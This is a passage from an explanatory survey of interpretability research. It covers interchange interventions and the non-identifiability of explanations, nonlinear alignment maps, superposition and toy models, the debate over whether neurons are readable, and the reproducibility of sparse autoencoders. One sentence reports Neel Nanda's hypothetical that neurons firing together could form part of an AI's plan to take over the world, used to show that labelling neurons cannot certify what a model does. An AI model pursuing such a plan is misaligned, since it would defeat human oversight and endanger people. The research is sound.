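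The first section rejected one explanation of the film network, in which neuron A counts praising words, neuron B counts complaining words, and the network subtracts. In fact A is max(0, p − n), B is max(0, n − p), and the score is A − B. The warm review has three praising words and one complaining word, and the hostile review has one and four. Suppose we copy the praise count from the hostile review into the warm one. The algorithm then gives 1 − 1 = 0. In the network, A drops from 2 to 0 and B stays at 0, so the score is also 0, and the wrong explanation passes. A longer review, with six praising words and two complaining words, has A = 4 and B = 0. The full set of swaps is:

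| Base | Source of praise count | Algorithm | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | Hostile | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Hostile | Warm | 3 − 4 = −1 | 2 − 3 = −1 |
| Warm | Long | 6 − 1 = 5 | 4 − 0 = 4 |
| Hostile | Long | 6 − 4 = 2 | 4 − 3 = 1 |
| Long | Warm | 3 − 2 = 1 | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| Long | Hostile | 1 − 2 = −1 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

If we also count the three cases where a review is its own source, the outputs match in 5 of 9 cases, an accuracy of 56%. With only the first two reviews, the accuracy would have been 100%. The correct explanation has a single variable, the surplus of praise over complaints, which A and B jointly represent. This explanation is 100% accurate on any set of reviews.

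### Every explanation of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations in networks small enough to search thoroughly. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They first ran every possible circuit on its own and found 85 that always gave the right answer. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, whose values matched the activations at every step from input to output. They found an average of 536 such readings per circuit, about 45,500 in total.

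They also searched in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that could hold each algorithm's variables with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy. Both algorithms fit the network, with 159 ways in total to assign their variables to neurons.

One circuit can have many readings because an activation can take many values but a logic gate has only two, so the researcher has to choose a cut-off. The team lists all 24 readings of one circuit from another XOR network. One of its neurons has a low activation when the inputs differ, a higher one when both are 0, and the highest when both are 1. With a low cut-off, this neuron detects that the inputs are equal, and in some readings the output neuron gets the answer by reversing its signal. With a higher cut-off, it detects that both inputs are 1, and the output neuron can instead copy the answer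 from the neuron next to it.

The counts exaggerate the variety, though. Some of the 24 readings differ only in how they treat a combination of values that never occurs. The interchange test was also much more selective. Of 56 formulas for XOR that the team tried on this network, only four fitted, in 12 placements, and two of the four differ only in swapping true and false for the intermediate values. But this test still left more than one explanation. For example, either of two neurons in the first layer could represent whether at least one input is 1.

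When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the one that began with algorithms. No network had exactly one reading of its circuits, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement of an algorithm. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the reduction was no longer significant beyond four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

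None of the usual criteria picked out a single explanation. Many circuits made no errors, many interpretations were consistent, and several algorithms had perfect interchange-intervention accuracy. Preferring the sparsest explanation did not resolve this either, and the team doubts that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

XOR has only four possible inputs, so an explanation of a network that computes it has few cases to account for. Méloux and colleagues accept that large models may be different, but they say anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why. The problem also arose in the dispute about networks that combine card shuffles, where two teams had incompatible explanations and each had interventions that supported its own.

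### A theorem about alignment maps

In the examples so far, each variable belonged to particular neurons. But networks often spread a variable over many neurons. Distributed alignment search, the patching method mentioned in the section on GPT-2, allows for this. It uses a reversible function called an alignment map to transform a layer's activations into new values. The researcher replaces some of the new values with those from the source run and transforms the result back into activations. The search adjusts the map until the network's outputs match the algorithm's. Researchers normally use a linear map, in which each new value is a weighted sum of activations, but the theory of causal abstraction doesn't require a linear one.

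Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the test becomes empty if there are no limits on the map. For any algorithm and any network that solve the same task, some map makes them match perfectly under every interchange intervention. The theorem has five assumptions:

- It is possible to number the inputs one by one, even if the list never ends. This is true of sentences.
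- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- For every layer and every possible output, some setting of the activations produces that output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues consider all five reasonable for common models, though they concede that the second and third can fail.

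The film network shows how a map can rescue a wrong explanation. Its third neuron, C = p + n, has no effect on the score, but with its help a map can recover both word counts:

p = (C + A − B)/2

n = (C − A + B)/2

Suppose we again copy the long review's praise count into the warm review. The map turns the warm review's activations (A = 2, B = 0, C = 4) into the counts 3 and 1. We replace the 3 with 6, and the map turns 6 and 1 into the activations for a review with those counts (A = 5, B = 0, C = 7). The score is now 5, as the algorithm predicts, whereas copying A alone gave 4. The accuracy of the wrong explanation rises from 56% to 100%, even though neither A nor B is a word counter. The test no longer shows what the network does, because the map itself separates the two counts and then subtracts one from the other.

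The proof constructs such maps layer by layer. It shows only that a suitable map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tested whether they could find one by training. They used reversible neural networks for the nonlinear maps.

In one task, a small network receives two pairs of vectors and must determine whether comparing the vectors within each pair gives the same result. The obvious algorithm makes each comparison separately and then compares the results. With linear maps, the accuracy of this algorithm dropped substantially in the network's third layer, which would suggest that the two results are no longer stored there in a simple form. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the results were stored. With the most complex map, accuracy exceeded 80% even on a network with random weights. The accuracy of another algorithm, which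 begins by copying the first vector, stayed near 50% with every kind of map. The team suspects that its maps were too small for this algorithm, so in practice training does not always find the map that the theorem guarantees.

The other main task was identifying the indirect object, using Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. In "Mary and John … John gave a drink to", the correct next word, "Mary", makes the order ABBA. Only the models with 160 million weights or more learned the task. Yet with nonlinear maps, the algorithm reached 100% accuracy on models of every size even when their weights were random. The most complex map was nearly perfect at every stage of the largest model's training, although the model began to do the task only after about 3,000 steps. Linear maps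 came close to perfect only on the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites this work as proof that causal abstraction can find explanations in random networks. The theorem doesn't prove that, because it assumes that the network solves the task. The results on random networks come from the experiments, where the maps failed on test sentences containing names that were absent from the training sentences. Testing the maps on new names would therefore have revealed the problem.

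### Explanations as fitted models

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which first appeared in December 2025 and has since been revised, treats all these results as one statistical problem. Correcting for the number of comparisons was enough to fix the dead-salmon analysis from the first section, but the paper argues that interpretability has a deeper problem, because the evidence often doesn't determine the explanation. It distinguishes four kinds of failure:

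- Estimation error comes from limited data. An automated search may return a different circuit when it uses different sentences.
- Misspecification means that none of the allowed explanations fits well, as when a researcher looks for linear features in a network that stores information in another way.
- Non-identifiability means that several explanations fit equally well.
- A mismatch between measurement and claim occurs, for example, when a probe shows that a network encodes something and the researcher concludes that the network uses it.

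The paper traces the problem to non-identifiability, for which it gives two causes. The first is underspecification, where there is too little evidence to tell the candidate explanations apart, as when we tested the film network on only two reviews. The second is overdetermination, where the network has several pathways that can each produce the behaviour on their own.

As an example of overdetermination, suppose a network copies its input, which is 0 or 1, into two neurons, L and R, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. The output is still right if we set one neuron to zero, so L alone, R alone, and both together are all sufficient circuits. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves L and R tied, and no impartial rule can choose between them because they are interchangeable. Interventions can distinguish these circuits. If we set L to 1 when the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit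 with R alone predicts 0. The same experiment on R rules out L alone, so only the circuit with both neurons remains. A search for the smallest sufficient circuit, the goal of much of the work in the last section, would find one neuron and miss its backup.

The paper proposes treating an explanation as a surrogate, a simple model that researchers fit to the network to answer questions about it. They must specify which questions matter and how much, which explanations are allowed, and how to measure error. The best explanation is the one with the lowest average error, and the task is identifiable if only one explanation achieves it. Interchange-intervention accuracy fits this scheme because it equals 1 minus the average error when the questions are equally weighted interchange interventions and each wrong output counts as one error.

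If at least one allowed explanation fits perfectly, adding questions can't increase the number of perfect explanations, and allowing more kinds of explanation can't reduce it. This helps explain the earlier results, because XOR has only four inputs and so provides few questions, while unrestricted alignment maps allow far too many explanations. When several explanations remain tied, the paper recommends reporting all of them rather than only the one the method returned.

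### Testing against random networks

Earlier sections described checks that compare an attribution map or a circuit with a random alternative. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this idea into a general test. The researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to a number of copies with random weights, then calculates

p-value = (1 + copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (1 + all copies)

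The smallest possible p-value is 1/21 with 20 copies, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and about 0.01 with 100 copies. The nonlinear maps that reached 100% on random language models would have failed this test, because no trained model could score higher.

The paper tried the test on three probing results, with 100 random copies each:

| What the probe predicts | Model | Result against random copies |
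|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | No layer is distinguishable |
| Each word's part of speech | BERT | Only the middle layers do better |
| The location of a named place | Pythia, 160 million weights | The last layers do better |

On film reviews, probes on every layer of BERT had easily beaten random guessing, but the location result shows that guessing is a poor baseline. A probe can explain about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude from the input word embeddings, before any layer has processed them, and about 38% after they pass through layers with random weights. Only what the trained layers add beyond these baselines is evidence that they compute anything about geography. A layer that adds nothing beyond them may still contain geographic information that came from the input.

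The paper also asks researchers to report their findings in a fixed way:

1. State the behaviour, the questions, the allowed explanations and the measure of error.
2. Report how much error the best explanation leaves.
3. Say whether the evidence supports one explanation or a group, and report the whole group.
4. Measure the uncertainty, for example by resampling the data or changing the seed.
5. Compare the result with suitable null models.
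6. State whether the claim is about description, prediction or cause, and which alternatives remain.

Much of this takes little compute, even for large models. Resampling can reuse stored activations, and some null models need at most one extra run. The scheme requires researchers to disclose which questions they chose, but it doesn't stop them from choosing questions that favour the explanation they prefer.

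### Restricting maps, adding interventions or accepting several explanations

One response is to allow only simple alignment maps, usually linear ones. The experiments on Pythia give this some support, because linear maps did much worse on models that could not do the task. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they cannot turn the intuition into a formal argument. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may have learned part of the task themselves. In the film network, the formulas for the two word counts are linear, so a linear map can give the wrong explanation 100% too, although it sometimes has to set a neuron to a negative value that it could never produce. (The rotations that distributed alignment search normally uses would exclude this map.)

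If researchers allow only linear maps, they can miss a variable that the network stores nonlinearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some networks store variables this way. They also can't use the result to show that storage is linear, because they assumed it. They could compare maps of different complexity, but then they would need a rule for weighing accuracy against complexity. Researchers had the same debate about probes and never settled it.

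Another response is to use more varied interventions, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends as the main remedy for overdetermination. Such interventions separated the candidates in the example with L and R, but there we knew which neurons to change. In a large network, a backup pathway may be active only in certain contexts, and nobody knows in advance which experiments would reveal it. Researchers would therefore have to run many more experiments, with no assurance of including the right ones. More interchange interventions also can't help if the map is unrestricted, because the theorem already covers all of them. Testing a map on inputs not used to train it is more promising, as the failure on new names showed.

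The third response is to accept several explanations and judge them by their usefulness. Wu, Geiger and colleagues defended distributed alignment search partly on these grounds, since its explanations let researchers predict and change a model's outputs even if they misdescribe the mechanism the model normally uses. Physics has a precedent in the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which, as Méloux and colleagues point out, describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions.

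This means giving up the claim that the network really works in the way described. Anyone who believes that a network runs one particular algorithm still needs evidence that singles it out. Two explanations of a network can agree on every input researchers have tried and disagree on the next one, whereas the two versions of mechanics always agree. Several explanations may therefore be good enough for adjusting a model's behaviour on familiar inputs, but they are a weak basis for predicting what it will do in untested situations.

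## Superposition: a central assumption under dispute

To explain a network, researchers must first choose the units of the explanation. Much of mechanistic interpretability assumes that single neurons, the obvious choice, are the wrong units because a neuron may help to represent many unrelated things.

The assumption goes back to research on InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google introduced in 2014. *Zoom In* (2020), by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, reported that one of its neurons responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. A neuron that responds to several seemingly unrelated things is called polysemantic. AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* gives what became the usual reading, that as far as anyone could tell, the neuron was not responding to something cats and cars share. *Zoom In* also described a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into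 a set of dog neurons. The team thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to retrieve, and called this superposition.

According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. Each feature is a direction, a fixed pattern of activations across many neurons. A single neuron is part of many patterns, so it responds to many features. If this is right, the mixture of things that activate a neuron is largely arbitrary, and researchers have to separate the features before they can study them. Sparse autoencoders, which the next section covers, are the main attempt to separate them.

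### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built networks small enough to show superposition directly. The input x is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. Each number is zero with probability S, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A table of weights, W, compresses the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n. The same weights, transposed, then expand it again:

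h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, like the "max" in the film network, and b adds a constant to each output. Training adjusts W and b to bring x′ as close as possible to x. The loss sums the squared errors, weighted by each feature's importance.

With five features and two dimensions, each feature is an arrow in the plane. The entries of WᵀW measure how much the arrows overlap. For two arrows of length 1, the overlap is the cosine of the angle between them, so arrows at right angles don't interfere. At most two arrows in the plane can be at right angles to each other. When features are often active, the network represents only the two most important ones, at right angles. When features are rarely active and equally important, it arranges all five as a pentagon, with 72° between neighbours.

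Feature 1 points at 0°, feature 2 at 72°, and so on. If we leave out b and give each active feature the value 1, the network produces these outputs:

| Feature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only 1 active, before ReLU | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Only 1 active, after ReLU | 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 3 active, after ReLU | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |

When only feature 1 is active, its two neighbours get cos 72°, or about 0.31, instead of 0, so the squared error is 2 × 0.31², or 0.19. A network that keeps two features and ignores three makes no error if the active feature is one of the two and an error of 1 if it isn't, which averages 0.6. The pentagon is much better for inputs with one active feature. Without the ReLU, however, the two values of −0.81 would raise its error to 1.5, and a purely linear version of the model never uses superposition. Training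 also makes b slightly negative, which removes some of the remaining interference, and it lengthens the arrows to compensate.

The pentagon does badly when features occur together. In the last row of the table, features 1 and 3 are active, but the network gives its highest output to feature 2, which is absent. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* (Astral Codex Ten) describes the same confusion, where activating "dog" and "heart" together produces "apple". If all five features are active, the arrows cancel out. The network then outputs only zeros and has an error of 5, compared with 3 for the network that keeps two features.

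These collisions do little harm when features are rarely active, because two are seldom active at once. If each of five features is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the others, 77% of inputs contain no active feature, 20% contain one, and 2% contain two or more. If each is active on half of inputs, 81% of inputs contain two or more.

Elhage and colleagues found that the network switched sharply between not representing a feature, overlapping it with others and giving it its own dimension as they varied how rare and how important the feature was. In a network with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the features settled into regular shapes such as opposite pairs, triangles and pentagons. Elhage and colleagues thought these shapes might be "too elegant to be true" of networks in general.

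### What the toy model leaves open

The toy model shows that trained networks can use superposition, and the arithmetic explains why it benefits them. Elhage and colleagues also trained small networks to compute the absolute values of overlapping features, so networks can compute in superposition as well as store features in it. But they warn that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

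One reason for caution is that the toy network is trained only to recover every feature, while a language model has to predict the next word and can discard anything that doesn't help. The features in the basic experiments are also independent, so the network gains nothing by grouping them. In photographs, different kinds of car look alike, and a network with too few neurons could use one neuron for all of them. Elhage and colleagues expected correlations between features to matter in practice but were far from a full theory of how they change the result.

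Another question is where superposition occurs. In the basic model, turning all five arrows by the same angle leaves WᵀW unchanged, so neither of the two numbers in h has a meaning of its own. By contrast, each neuron in a layer applies ReLU or a similar function to its own sum, which makes individual neurons special. The compressed layer is therefore more like a transformer's residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to, than a layer of neurons.

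In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. She argues that overlap everywhere would cause too much interference, that correcting the errors would probably use more resources than superposition saved, and that the residual stream needs compression much more. She also cites a weight-decomposition method that found fewer working components than neurons in the MLP layers. Her arguments are not a proof, but they make it plausible that neurons are readable even if superposition is common elsewhere in the network.

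A polysemantic neuron also need not be a sign of superposition, a distinction that *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains at length. Neuron C in the film network responds to both praising words and complaining words. The network has three neurons for two word counts, so a lack of room can't be the reason C responds to both. One could also deny that C is polysemantic, because "opinion words" describes everything it responds to. Much of the recent dispute is about whether other neurons also have a single description that covers everything they respond to.

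### The cat-and-car neuron reinterpreted

On 15 October 2026, Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, rejected its interpretation in an essay titled *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1 and that most neurons in modern language models are understandable, but calls the essay a working hypothesis. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an AI start-up that studies interpretability.

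In his new account, the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape, which appears both in a cat's pointed face and in the front of a car seen at an angle. *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (Hindustan Times) reports that the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Round shapes inhibit it, according to *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* (Head Topics). These cases make the V shape more convincing than a description invented to cover cats and cars. For example, "things with two bright eyes or headlights" would also cover both, but it would not predict a response to the corner of a pool table.

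Cammarata also rejects the superposition interpretation of the car-and-dog circuit. If the network had stored the car among the dog neurons, some later neuron should recover it from the combination, but he says none does. As far as he knows, nobody has published a second circuit of the kind the hypothesis requires.

He attributes the illegible neurons in InceptionV1's deep layers to the architecture, which made those layers overflow, and to the weak tools researchers used to inspect them. He retrained the network with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data. He judges 99–100% of the neurons in the new version's last layer easy to interpret, while almost none were interpretable in the original. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that smaller ones used broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, instead of combining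 unrelated things in one neuron.

This conflicts with a simple extrapolation from the toy model, in which a network short of space overlaps its features. It doesn't contradict the toy model itself, because the features there are independent and no broader concept could cover them. If the new InceptionV1 results hold up, the shared structure of real images may explain the difference.

Many neurons still respond to several things. Cammarata attributes most of these cases to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts responding to related things as it develops during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would find the combination arbitrary. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi quotes another of Cammarata's examples, a neuron that responded mostly to "pr"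 but also to strings of encoded text that contained "pr" words when decoded.

Other work on image networks supports looking beyond single neurons. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers of the same network and found curve detectors that were not apparent from single neurons. The method also split some polysemantic neurons into features with clearer meanings. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared the most important neurons in AlexNet, another image classifier, with principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. The components accounted for more of what the network represents, and people in a user study found them easier to interpret. Cammarata could attribute some of this to older architectures, but a neuron with a sensible description may still be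 a worse unit than a combination of neurons.

### Why 1.7%, 70% and 90% are not comparable

The figures that attracted the most attention come from a 2023 study in which Cammarata and others at OpenAI had GPT-4 write short explanations of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, a larger language model related to GPT-2 small. They judged each explanation by how well someone relying on it could predict the neuron's activations. Of about 307,000 neurons, 5,203 (1.7%) had an explanation that captured more than half of the variance in their activations. Cammarata describes this figure as the project's most generous measure.

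The essay's new estimate comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a much newer model. It counts neuron poles, the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, though many of these also respond to a few closely related things. About 7% have two related jobs, and he can't yet explain the other 2–4%. For GPT-2 XL, the Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons.

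The 1.7% and 70% figures come from the same model but count different things. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Suppose its activation is 10 on one passage about the Titanic, 5 on each of four passages about related subjects, and 0 on five others. The explanation "mentions the Titanic" identifies the strongest response but captures only 49% of the variance. The neuron would therefore fail the 2023 test, although a reader asking whether it has one main job would pass it.

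A better explanation, such as "the Titanic, and to a lesser extent other ships and steam engines", would capture much more of the variance. Some of the improvement since 2023 may therefore be due to better tools and descriptions. To find out how much, someone would have to score new explanations of the 500 neurons with the old threshold. Sampling error matters much less, at about four percentage points either way with 500 neurons.

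The Qwen figure differs in more respects. It comes from a new model, and a neuron that detects one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative can count as two clean poles. Cammarata says the percentage depends on how far down into weak activations one looks and on what one counts as a single thing. He advises against giving the number much weight, and says he kept it because early reviewers wanted at least a rough one. In an otherwise favourable review, thezvi also objects that going from 1.7% to 90% was not an "apples-to-apples" improvement.

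### Readable neurons and understood networks

Neel Nanda, the first author of the modular-addition study and now head of interpretability at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He objected that the essay defined what counts as a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still looked polysemantic.

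This is partly a dispute about words. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* points out that researchers use at least five criteria for whether a unit has a single meaning:

- It activates on a coherent set of inputs.
- It reliably detects a particular concept.
- A short description covers its behaviour.
- It plays a single causal role in the model's computation.
- Nobody can split it into smaller components.

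A unit can meet some of these and fail others. Neuron C in the film network has a perfect short description, "the number of opinion words", but it has no causal role in the score and splits easily into praise and complaint. The essay's first version described the cat-and-car neuron too simply. Head Topics reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. His main point still holds, because the combination is not arbitrary, but the revision gives Nanda some support on the definition.

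Nanda also worries, according to the Hindustan Times, that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without ever being sure they know everything it does. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Even if researchers labeled every neuron correctly, they would not know from the labels what a combination of neurons does.

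Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports the views of two more critics. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. His figure is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, since someone can know what most neurons respond to and still know very little about how the network uses them.

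### The companion paper and an outside test

On 10 November 2026, Goodfire published the technical companion promised in the essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B instead of Qwen3-32B, so their work doesn't repeat the audit behind the 90% estimate. They also examined what each neuron contributes to circuits, which partly answers the complaint that a label doesn't show how the model uses a neuron.

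Their model is a mixture of experts, which sends each word piece to a few of its many groups of neurons. When the team ablated the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen groups, the loss rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from its strongest positive and negative activations, roughly the top and bottom 3%. Most neurons had a single kind of computational role, or one that mattered overwhelmingly more than the rest. The team accepts that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

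AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron they studied, and the team tested whether the descriptions worked:

- A judge model used them to tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- Replacing a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description undid 73% of the damage from ablating it, relative to the most that was recoverable.
- The agents could write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion word pieces.

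The second result is the most informative, because predicting activations well enough to repair the model requires a fairly precise description. A vague description such as "ships" would often be enough to tell passages about the Titanic from random text. However, the second test covers only strong activations.

An outside check appeared on 28 November. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a blog post, asked how many neurons a model must keep for each word piece if its loss may rise by no more than the same 2.9%. It covered 23 openly available models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. In all four families of ordinary, or dense, models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, for example, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The absolute number rose, because the larger models have so many more neurons:

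| Family | Model size (weights) | Neurons needed per word piece |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The 7.8% of neurons that Tigges and colleagues kept in Goodfire's own model excludes a group of always-active neurons, which they had not ablated. Counting that group, inneratom-ai found that the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, and that 12% would be enough if all the neurons competed on equal terms. inneratom-ai's post also found that neurons in two other mixture-of-experts models looked selective largely because the model had already sorted the tokens into groups. inneratom-ai had not run that check on Goodfire's model, and expects it might behave differently.

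These results qualify the claim of sparsity but don't test whether the neurons are readable. No independent team appears to have repeated the 90% estimate. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study of it. The counts partly support the worry about completeness, because a person could not follow how 286,000 neurons combine to predict one word, even if each had a clear label.

Specific behaviours may need far fewer neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects. They also found small sets of neurons that handled an intermediate step, such as working out which state a city is in before naming the state's capital, and changed the model's answer by intervening on them. In their tests, circuits built from neurons were as sparse as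 those built from sparse autoencoder features. A different group published this work nine months before Cammarata's essay, so the case for neurons doesn't depend on Goodfire alone.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined transcoders, which are separate networks trained to imitate a layer of neurons using a large dictionary of features. Many of the learned features had nearly the same inputs, outputs and activations as a single neuron. The remaining features varied between training seeds, but they included many interpretable concepts that no single neuron represented and that studying neurons one at a time would miss.

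## Sparse autoencoders: what repeats and what beats a simpler method

If a network represents more features than it has neurons, researchers need a larger set of units to analyze than the neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns such a set from the network's activations, without researchers specifying which concepts to look for. Many teams have adopted SAEs since 2023, so there is now good evidence on whether SAE results repeat and whether they beat those of null models and simpler methods.

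### Rewriting activations as a short sum

An SAE is a second, much simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the model they want to explain. Let h be the list of activations at one point in the model for one word piece. The encoder turns h into a longer list of coefficients, z, most of which are zero. The decoder then rebuilds h from z as well as it can:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

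ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The tables W_enc and W_dec contain weights, the two b terms are constants, and σ is a function such as ReLU. Each column of W_dec is one item in the dictionary. It is a direction of length 1, and its coefficient in z sets how much of that direction to add. The dictionary often has 16 to 64 times as many items as h has numbers. Training adjusts the weights to reduce

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

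The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the coefficients and is weighted by λ.

Suppose h has two numbers and the dictionary has three items: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) is 3 times the first item plus 4 times the second, and also 5 times the third. Both descriptions are exact, but with λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.7 for the first and 0.5 for the second, so training favours the single item. The loss rewards short descriptions, whether or not the model uses the items in them.

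Later designs control sparsity in other ways. TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest coefficients. If the encoder in the example uses the three items as its weights, its raw outputs for (3, 4) are 3, 4 and 5. With k = 1, the SAE keeps only the 5, and the decoder returns (3, 4). For (4, 3), the outputs are 4, 3 and 4.8, so the SAE keeps the third item again and returns (2.88, 3.84), with a squared error of 1.96. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of activations, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each item.

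Researchers call the items features, in the hope that they match what the model represents. Early results were encouraging. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken et al., 2023) applied SAEs to a one-layer transformer and found features for things like DNA sequences. A year later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton et al., 2024) applied them to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers fixed it at a high value, Claude mentioned the bridge in unrelated answers and claimed to be the bridge. This showed that some features track a recognisable concept and affect what the model writes, but not whether another SAE would have found the same features.

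### Two seeds, two dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with different random seeds for the starting weights, but with the same language model and the same training text in the same order. An SAE can list its features in any order, so they paired the features of two SAEs with an algorithm that maximizes average similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7 between the two directions.

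Two SAEs with about 33,000 features each, trained on one layer of a Pythia model with 160 million weights, shared 42% of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. Even with nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in one SAE matched nothing in the other eight. Some of the unmatched features were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A researcher who trains a single SAE will therefore miss interpretable features that another run would have found.

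Earlier work reported more consistent results across seeds. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) described its training runs as robust to the seed, and according to Paulo and Belrose, earlier studies of GPT-2 found that more than 90% of features were shared. Those studies used smaller dictionaries and ReLU SAEs, and Paulo and Belrose also found that both increase the overlap.

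Song and colleagues (2025) replied that researchers can measure how consistent features are and make them more consistent by choosing a suitable design. A much larger experiment partly supports this. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of the other runs. This figure is not directly comparable with the 30% and 42% above, because the team compared only decoder directions and used smaller dictionaries on a different model.

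The average conceals two groups, because most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The sizes of these groups depended on the design:

| SAE type | Active features | Variance explained | Features in at least 95% of runs | Features in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
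| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The design with the most consistent features reconstructed the activations worst. More training improved consistency, but about 8% of TopK features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

Removing unstable features also did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features to allow for their lower activity. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings for 39% of unstable features and 11% of stable ones. Stable features more often responded to phrases and broader meanings.

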